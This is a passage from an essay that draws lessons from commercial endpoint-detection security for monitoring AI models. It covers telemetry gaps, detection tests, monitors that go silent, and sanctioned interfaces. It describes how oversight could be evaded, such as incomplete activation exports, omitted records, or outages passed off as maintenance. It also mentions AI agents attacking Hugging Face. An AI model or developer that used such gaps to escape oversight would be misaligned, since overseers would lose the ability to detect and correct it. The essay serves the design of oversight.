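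These changes do not ban security drivers from the Windows kernel. Cimpanu (2026) describes the move as partial in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, and CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already provides. Apple went further with macOS. It introduced new interfaces for security products, gave companies a year to adopt them, and then removed every company's kernel access.

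### What security companies might lose

Geller collected several objections in March 2026, before the platform's release. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows specialist, said that a kernel driver can stop a new program before it does anything, while a monitor outside the kernel learns about the program only after it has started. A short-lived malicious program might have done its damage by then. The released platform lets products block actions, which seems to answer part of this objection, but independent tests will have to show whether the blocking is fast enough.

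Jeff Tang, a security consultant, warned that a monitor outside the kernel has no more power than the malicious software it's meant to stop. Tony Anscombe of ESET worried about delays, because customers who find their computers slower may start turning protections off. Security companies also compete with Microsoft, so they have commercial reasons to resist depending on it. Their technical objections may still be right, and Microsoft evidently took them seriously enough to design the platform with its competitors. Cimpanu sees this collaboration as a way for Microsoft to avoid accusations of favouring Defender.

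Just after the September 2024 meeting, Watkiss wrote *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change*, in which Sophos lists eight interfaces that could reduce its need for kernel drivers. The table compares this list with the areas Microsoft names in its announcement of the first release.

| What Sophos suggested | Named in the first release |
|---|---|
| Control access to files | Yes |
| Control access to the registry, where Windows keeps its settings | Yes |
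| Monitor and control running programs | Yes |
| Inspect and control network traffic | No |
| Approve or block kernel drivers | No |
| Attach protected notes to files and programs, such as whether a product has checked them | No |
| Observe activity inside other programs | No |
| Protect the security product from tampering | No |

Microsoft's announcement introduces its list of areas with "such as", so the platform may cover others. The platform also covers the Object Manager, which controls programs' access to shared resources and might help prevent tampering. Even so, security companies probably still have good reasons to keep some of their drivers after the first release.

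A sanctioned interface can also cover an activity but leave out an important detail. Watkiss cites a Windows event service that reports some of the same activity as Sophos's own code but omits information Sophos needs to protect the computer. An AI developer could likewise give an overseer activations from only every tenth layer, or activations averaged over a whole reply, and describe this as access to internals. The overseer might not find out what was missing until a probe failed.

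One safeguard is for the maker to use the same interface as outsiders. If Defender comes to rely fully on the new platform, Microsoft will have a strong reason to fix the platform's gaps. Apollo Research demands that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as a developer's own staff, which would create a similar incentive.

### How much the monitors catch

Karantzas and Patsakis tested eleven leading products with four scripted attacks that imitated a skilled group trying to stay hidden. The products failed to prevent and log most of the attacks. Products that failed to block an attack often didn't record it either, though the researchers had expected them to. Some recorded fragments without raising an alert.

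These results are five years old, and the researchers designed the attacks to attract little attention. They also tested the products without the firewalls and other defences that a company would normally have. Better detection rules might have improved the scores. The experiment is good evidence that serious gaps existed, but it does not show how often real intruders got through.

Results from MITRE, an American non-profit that imitates known hacking groups to test security products, look better. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) found that in the 2020 and 2022 rounds, an average of about 80% of the products could see a given attack technique, but the share for the same technique sometimes differed greatly between rounds. An attacker can carry out one technique in several ways, and a product that sees one version may miss another. Lie detectors trained on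 activations had a similar weakness on new kinds of lies.

Vendors' preparation may explain some of the difference between MITRE's results and those of Karantzas and Patsakis. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that companies can improve their products to prepare for the test. This is useful if it protects customers better, but it also means that the scores are for products whose makers knew a test was coming.

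MITRE also depends on companies agreeing to take part. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number of participating companies fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, when Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew. Clancy conceded that MITRE may have made the 2025 test too hard. Several companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, have since joined a new programme run by the British firm SE Labs, which expects to publish results in January 2027. When participation is voluntary, a tester that makes its tests harder risks losing the companies it most needs to test. An AI evaluator without legal powers could easily have the same problem.

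In March 2026, the Austrian testing organisation AV-Comparatives ran a 14-stage attack against endpoint detection products with their blocking features turned off, to measure detection alone. It counted immediate alerts separately from records that staff would have to search for. *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026) reports that nine products earned certification but gives the number tested as seven, so the failure rate is unclear. In a separate test of prevention and response, 11 of 14 products passed, according to AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026).

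### Missing records and missed evidence

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that "a detector cannot find what the telemetry does not record", where telemetry means the records a monitor sends back. *APTInvestBench* (2026) measures how much the choice of records matters. It gives AI agents the records of simulated intrusions and asks them to work out what the intruder did. The table shows how many of the intruder's actions an investigator could in principle establish from different sets of records.

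| Records available | Actions with enough evidence |
|---|---|
| Computers and network | 97.3% |
| Both, but only a sample | 94.7% |
| Computers only | 85.3% |
| Both, with selected records suppressed | 85.3% |
| Both, with limited retention | 65.3% |
| Network only | 37.3% |

Records from the computers were much more useful than network records, but 12% of actions appeared only in the network records. This supports combining instruments, such as a record of activations inside a data centre and a gateway that records its traffic. Limited retention did more damage than deliberate suppression of selected records, so an overseer should settle how long a developer must keep its data before arguing over which data to collect.

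The AI investigators often failed to use the evidence they had. Among actions that could be established from either set of records, their reports cited sufficient evidence for only 27.5% with the full records and 25.9% with records from the computers alone. The actions they supported also differed between the two conditions. Only 64.5% of those supported with the full records were also supported with the computer records alone. An overseer that got better access to a model's internals could still miss most of what the data contained.

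### When a monitor goes silent

Intruders often try to disable these monitors or stop them from detecting particular events. If a monitor normally reports every few minutes, the central service can detect when the reports stop, even if the monitor couldn't send an alert.

A silent monitor is stronger evidence of an intrusion when monitors rarely go silent for harmless reasons. In a made-up company with 10,000 laptops, 500 might be silent on a given day because their owners are on holiday or have shut them down. If an intruder silences one more, security staff have 501 cases to consider. A data centre with 1,000 servers that should always be running might have only two harmless failures in a day. If an intruder silenced one server's monitor there, staff would have three cases and could investigate them all.

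This should make silence a useful signal for AI oversight. But the monitor itself can cause the silence, as happened on a very large scale in the CrowdStrike outage. A developer could also call any interruption maintenance, so the overseer and developer would need to agree in advance on when maintenance may happen and what the developer must do to make up for lost data.

A monitor that leaves out selected records is harder to notice than one that stops reporting. Numbering the records can reveal later deletions, but not events the monitor never recorded. Omissions are easier to detect with activations because the overseer can calculate how many there should be. A 1,000-token reply from the 80-layer Llama 3 70B should produce 80,000 lists of numbers, one per token per layer, so an export with only 79,000 is incomplete. The overseer needs an independent count of the tokens, perhaps from users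 or a traffic recorder, because otherwise the developer could leave out the whole conversation.

### Records kept somewhere else

If a computer immediately sends its records to a central service, an intruder who later takes over the computer would also have to break into that service to change the records. An overseer could get similar protection by receiving activations, or at least hashes of them, as the model runs.

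This doesn't help if the record was false when it left the machine, so the overseer would still need recomputation or a similar check.

Someone also has to combine and examine the records. In November 2026, Bulgaria's government announced that it had removed a group of spies who had been in its networks for at least five years and had stolen tens of millions of documents. Officials blamed fragmented networks and the lack of a single monitoring platform, according to Cimpanu. An overseer that collects data from several developers in incompatible formats could have similar trouble noticing a pattern.

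### When the monitor causes the failure

Anscombe thought the CrowdStrike outage would probably have been much less severe if Falcon had run outside the kernel. The outage was also severe because the faulty update reached millions of computers before anyone could stop it. Microsoft now requires security companies to release updates gradually, which should limit the damage from a faulty update even if the software runs in the kernel.

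A monitor for AI models could fail in the same way. Software that interrupts a model at every layer could slow the service or bring it down, and if every developer used the same software, one bad update could affect them all at once. Developers can reasonably object to badly designed monitors for this reason. The objection is weaker against passive monitors, such as an optical splitter that copies network traffic, or against rerunning a sample of conversations on separate machines.

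Linux, which most AI servers run, offers a possible compromise. Its eBPF system lets an outside company run a small program in the kernel, but checks the program first and rejects it if it breaks certain safety rules. Watkiss explains that Sophos uses eBPF to monitor programs, files and network activity on Linux. The safety rules also limit what the monitor can do, and Watkiss thinks they would make it hard to use eBPF to block actions on Windows. These limits may not matter much to an overseer that only wants to observe. But eBPF can't guarantee accurate data if the developer has modified the kernel that runs it.

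### When the owner is the suspect

In EDR, the system's maker, the machine's owner and the suspect are different parties, which may not be true in AI oversight.

| | Company computer | Online game | Closed AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants the monitoring | The owner | The game company | The overseer |
| Who owns the machine | The company | The player | The developer or a cloud operator |
| Who makes the system | Microsoft or another outside company | Microsoft | Largely the developer |
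| Who is the suspect | An intruder | The player | The developer, its model, or both |

A company that suspects an intruder can reinstall Windows, compare the computer with others, or call in outside investigators. It does not want to deceive its own monitor. An AI developer under suspicion, however, might control the model, the software that serves it, the machines and the monitor's connection to the outside. That developer would then also have designed any sanctioned interface the monitor used.

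The comparison with EDR works much better when the suspect is the model. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, and it would have benefited from a monitor that detected the attack early. The developer is then in roughly the same position as a company with an intruder on its network, and can give the monitor deep access without working against its own interests. However, a developer that wants to stop a misbehaving model may still want to hide the incident from a regulator, so both the model and the developer can be suspects in the same case.

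A cloud company or chip maker, rather than the developer, could provide the interface. It would decide what an overseer may observe on machines it built or runs, as Microsoft does for Windows. NVIDIA already makes some of these decisions when it turns off performance counters under confidential computing. Such a company would still have a commercial interest in pleasing developers, as Microsoft has in selling Defender. The history of Windows suggests that competition law and public pressure can push such companies towards interfaces that others can use, but that this may take years.

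The EDR industry has shown that a central service can monitor very large numbers of machines, and that the maker of a system can replace some forms of deep access with safer interfaces if it works closely with the companies that need them. Its tests can't establish how many real intruders escape detection, because some are never found by anyone. The tests also don't show how a monitor would perform if the computer's owner were working against it. EDR products record events with a fairly clear meaning, such as a program opening a file, yet the Bulgarian spies still went unnoticed for five years. An overseer reading activations would first have to work out what the numbers meant.
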